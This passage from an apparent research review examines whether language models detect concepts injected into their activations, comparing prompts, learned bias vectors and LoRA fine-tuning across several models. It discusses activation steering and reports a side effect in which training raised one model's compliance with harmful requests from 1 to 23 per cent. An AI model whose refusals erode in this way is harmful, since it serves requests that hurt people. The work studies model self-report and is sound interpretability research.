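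Injection trials began to differ from control trials at about layer 48, well after the last layer that received the injection. The gap was widest at layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" in injection trials approached 100 per cent. It then fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

The lens is the same in both kinds of trial, so the gap between their readings at layer 60 shows that information about the injection reached the late layers in a form that favours "yes". The reading is not a hidden answer that the model then decides to withhold, because the last layers help work out the answer, and the lens applies a step that training fitted only to the final activations.

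### What a longer prompt changes

The researchers then extended the prompt with a document that explained how a model can use results stored for earlier tokens, stated that the model could introspect, and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9 per cent in injection trials but only to 0.8 per cent in control trials.

The document must have made the model's answer depend more strongly on the injection. The injection raised the log-odds of "yes" by about 0.4 with the plain prompt and by 4.4 with the document. If the document had only made the model more willing to say "yes", the injection would still have added about 0.4, raising the probability from 0.8 to about 1.2 per cent. The document changed none of the model's parameters, so the model already had the means to respond this strongly to the injection.

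It is less clear that the explanation in the document mattered. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested 24 prompts, combining four descriptions of the experiment with five documents or none. They report accuracy averaged over injection and control trials, which converts to net detection as

net detection = 2 × accuracy − 100

The accurate description with the introspection document gave +39 points. A false description, claiming that the researchers had retrained the model towards some concept, gave about +68 with the same document, so the model evidently couldn't identify the actual intervention. Asking more vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" gave +36 points with no document and +68 with meaningless Latin filler.

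The vague question may also be easier. As the paper acknowledges, if an injection makes cats more prominent in the activations, the model could truthfully say that a concept is salient without detecting any interference. Some documents also made the results worse. A poetic text about salience, combined with the accurate description, raised the probability of "yes" in control trials to 47 per cent, and the injection then lowered that probability.

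### Control questions, noise and a list of concepts

The researchers asked 34 unrelated questions to check for a general bias towards "yes" or a loss of confidence. The accurate description changed answers to clear factual questions by less than 0.2 percentage points on average.

That result alone would not rule out a general push towards "yes", because a large shift in log-odds can barely change the probability of a very confident "no". But responses to questions with no clear answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, moved by at most 8 percentage points, while a push of 4.4 in log-odds would have raised "yes" from 50 to 99 per cent. A general loss of confidence doesn't explain the main result either, because it would have to shrink the log-odds to about a twelfth of their original size, which would also have moved the factual answers a great deal.

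The answers to four questions about common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points. With several prompts, they shifted more than the answer about injection did. Some of the 39-point gain could therefore come from whatever makes uncertain answers unstable.

Random vectors of the same length had little effect. Across 16 of the prompts, they raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 percentage points on average, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors.

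In these experiments, the Coder could not name injected concepts without a list of options and often gave generic guesses, so the researchers gave it a numbered list of concepts in shuffled order and used the logit lens to read its choice at layer 62. With the accurate description and the introspection document, the right concept received about 30 per cent of the probability on average, compared with 11 per cent by chance.

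| Injected concept | Probability given to it when injected | Average probability over all injections |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| Cats | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The results for programming and truth look almost perfect, but the model also favoured those words when something else had been injected. Love is a better example of a correct choice, since the model was eight times more likely than average to choose it when it was injected. Some of the injected content clearly survives in the cache, but the model does not necessarily recognise it as injected. Its choices from the list carried the most information about the injected concept under a prompt with which yes-or-no detection was at chance.

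### Two larger models and no base model

The team repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B with three versions of each vector. The table gives net detection with the accurate description.

| Model | No document | Introspection document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | about 0 | +39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +50 | −24 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +10 | +77 |

Llama's net detection is 40 points higher than Qwen2.5-72B's without the document but about 100 points lower with it, although the two models are almost the same size. The document made Llama answer "yes" in 97 per cent of control trials. Singh and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B failed the injection test in their set-up. It also did poorly here with the plain prompt, but all five documents, including the one about balcony gardening, raised its net detection to at least +58.

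All three are instruct models. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that post-training may have taught the last layers to suppress claims of introspection. Alternatively, pretraining text may make such claims unlikely, or the model may default to "no" because the question is so unfamiliar. They call a comparison of base and instruct versions the most direct test and leave it to future work. So we don't know whether the signal at layer 60 exists before post-training or, if it does, whether it already fades in the last layers.

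### One learned vector in Gemma 3 27B

Macar and colleagues froze Gemma's parameters and trained a single bias vector of just 5,376 numbers, which they added to the output of one layer's MLP in every trial. They trained it on 400 concepts, each with ten injection trials and ten control trials. The target answer named the concept in injection trials and denied an injection in control trials.

The researchers tested the vector on 100 concepts not used in training. At layer 29, where it worked best, it raised the detection rate by 74.7 points and the rate of both detecting and naming the concept by 54.7 points, with no false positives.

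A constant vector contains no information about whether a particular trial has an injection, so it can only change how the model uses a signal that other parts of the model compute. For example, suppose a feature's output is max(0, s − 1.5), where s is 0 in control trials and 1 in injection trials, so the output is zero in both. Adding a constant 1 to s leaves the control output at zero but raises the injection output to 0.5.

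This makes the bias vector good evidence that the instruct version of Gemma computes more about injections than it reports, but not that the vector improves self-knowledge in general. The vector contains a direction that makes "YES" more likely, and it makes answers to questions about introspection much shorter. It also reduced Gemma's success rate at recognising answers that someone else had written in its name from 36 to 16 per cent. The researchers attribute such losses to the short, assertive answers used in training.

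### Teaching seven models to report injections

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained models much more extensively, using LoRA, which added roughly 80 million parameters to Qwen2.5 7B. Training took about four hours per model on one GPU.

The researchers built the training examples from 500 concepts at six injection strengths. In half of the detection examples, the model had to name an injected concept. In the rest, either the prompt suggested a different concept from the injected one, the injected vector was random, or nothing was injected. The researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary instructions to preserve the models' other skills. They then tested the models on 121 new concepts.

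| Instruct model | Detection before training | Detection after | Identification after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |

After training, the models made no false claims in the main test's control trials. In a separate test on Gemma 2 9B that varied which token received the injection, false positive rates were 4 to 6 per cent.

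Training raised the 7B Qwen model's score by 85 points, while the trained 32B model scored only 10 points higher than the trained 7B. The gap between sizes was much larger in the Llama family, at 44 points. But the 8B Llama detected 88 per cent of injections at the same depth in another of the paper's tests, so its score of 43 per cent here is probably not its limit.

In further tests of what it had learned, Gemma 2 9B correctly dismissed 94 per cent of random vectors. When the prompt named the wrong concept, the model still identified the right one 89 per cent of the time, but this fell to 70 per cent when the preceding text was about something else.

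The researchers also made concept vectors by other methods, scaled them to the same length and used cosine similarity to compare their directions with those of the training vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Detection rates were 64 to 96 per cent for vectors with a similarity of about 0.7 or more, and at most 9 per cent for those below 0.3. Gemma had therefore learned to detect directions similar to those of the training vectors, rather than any unusual state.

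The training had serious side effects. Gemma's score on a school maths test fell from 82.8 to 13.0 per cent, although applying the weights added in training at 90 per cent strength recovered about 20 points without losing detection. The 32B Qwen model complied with 23 per cent of harmful requests after training, up from 1 per cent. Since weakening refusals was enough to raise detection in Gemma 3 27B, it could also account for some of the gain here. Detecting an injection didn't make the models less susceptible to it. All five models tested were swayed more often by vectors that favoured a wrong answer.

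### Training small models to locate an injection

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning*, Hahami and colleagues avoided yes-or-no questions because they found that these were confounded in Llama 3.1 8B, where answers about thoughts and facts were correlated. An appendix wrongly treats the same correlation as proof of genuine sensitivity. The researchers injected a concept into one of ten sentences and trained the model to give that sentence's number. Because the prompt already stated that there was an injection, this training doesn't teach a model to tell injection trials from control trials.

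The researchers varied the layer and strength of the injection during training and tested the models on 50 new concepts. The averages below cover all layers and strengths tested, and chance is 10 per cent.

| Llama model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% |

The 1B model, the smallest, does worst before training and best after it. This doesn't mean that smaller models are better at introspection, because the untrained 3B and 8B models already reached 100 per cent at their best settings. The tests also covered all depths, while the training layers listed in the paper run only from 0 to 15, which is the whole of the 1B model but just the first half of the 8B model. Even so, a trained 1B model clearly beats an untrained 8B one on this task.

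When the researchers trained the 1B model on random vectors, it reached only 14.9 per cent, so it needed examples of meaningful directions. Their claim that the skill transferred to judging which of two injections was stronger gives only weak support to the "general mechanism" they propose. Average accuracy rose from 30.2 to 52.2 per cent, but chance on that task is 50 per cent. The trained model was perfect at some settings, so it must have done worse than chance at others.

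### Comparing sizes and training stages

These results make it hard to rank models by a single untrained score. Adding one document to the prompt changed the Coder's net detection by about 39 points, while all of Google's post-training changed detection in Gemma 3 27B by 41 points. The two studies measured detection differently, but a prompt can evidently affect detection about as much as post-training does.

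When every model gets the same prompt, the results depend on both how well the prompt suits each model and what the model can detect. OLMo's SFT checkpoint might do better with a different description of the experiment, and a base model might need a prompt that an accurate report would naturally continue. In a size comparison, the larger model's results might differ because it follows the instructions better or is more inclined to deny having thoughts.

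One improvement would be to try several prompts on each checkpoint, choose the best prompt using one set of concepts, and report its score on another set. If the SFT checkpoint still couldn't distinguish injection trials from control trials, its failure would be much more informative.

### Bringing out an ability or teaching a new one

Researchers could also give every checkpoint the same brief training before comparing them, but the training may create the ability it is supposed to reveal. If a model trained on thousands of labelled injections can detect new concepts, it has learned a general rule, but this does not show that it knew the rule before training.

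Fonseca Rivera and Africa give a mathematical reason why such a rule should be easy to learn. They treat a model's activations as varying around an average from prompt to prompt, with a covariance matrix Σ that describes this variation. An injection shifts the activations by αv. For the best possible detector, the separation between injection and control trials, measured in standard deviations, is

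separation = α · √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

If the activations vary equally in every direction, with standard deviation σ, the separation is α times the length of v, divided by σ. It doubles when the injection strength doubles, so the detection rate should rise steeply. In Gemma 2 9B the rate rose from 0 per cent at strength 0.5 to 56 per cent at strength 1 and 94 per cent at strength 2. Detection requires only a weighted sum of the activations, which is easy to learn through training. Because the injected signal is strong, it would be surprising if training could not teach the model to use it.

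Fonseca Rivera and Africa nevertheless argue that training redirects a computation the model already had. With the LoRA weights switched off, Gemma's later layers still transformed injected vectors in a regular, nearly linear way, but the result pointed in a direction that didn't trigger detection in the trained model. This shows that the signal passed through the untrained model, but not that the model used it to detect anything, so training could well have created the link between the signal and the model's answer.

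The less a method changes the model, the harder it is to explain the result as a new skill. Prompts change no parameters, and the bias vector is small and the same in every trial, so results from both support the view that some instruct models have an ability they don't normally show. LoRA training produces the highest scores, but it is much weaker evidence for this view because it trains millions of parameters.

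None of these experiments tried to bring out detection in a base model. Training a bias vector separately on each OLMo checkpoint would take little compute and would be a good first step. It would also be another way to test whether DPO only changed how the model uses an existing signal. If the vector helped only after DPO, that would suggest that preference training builds part of the detector.
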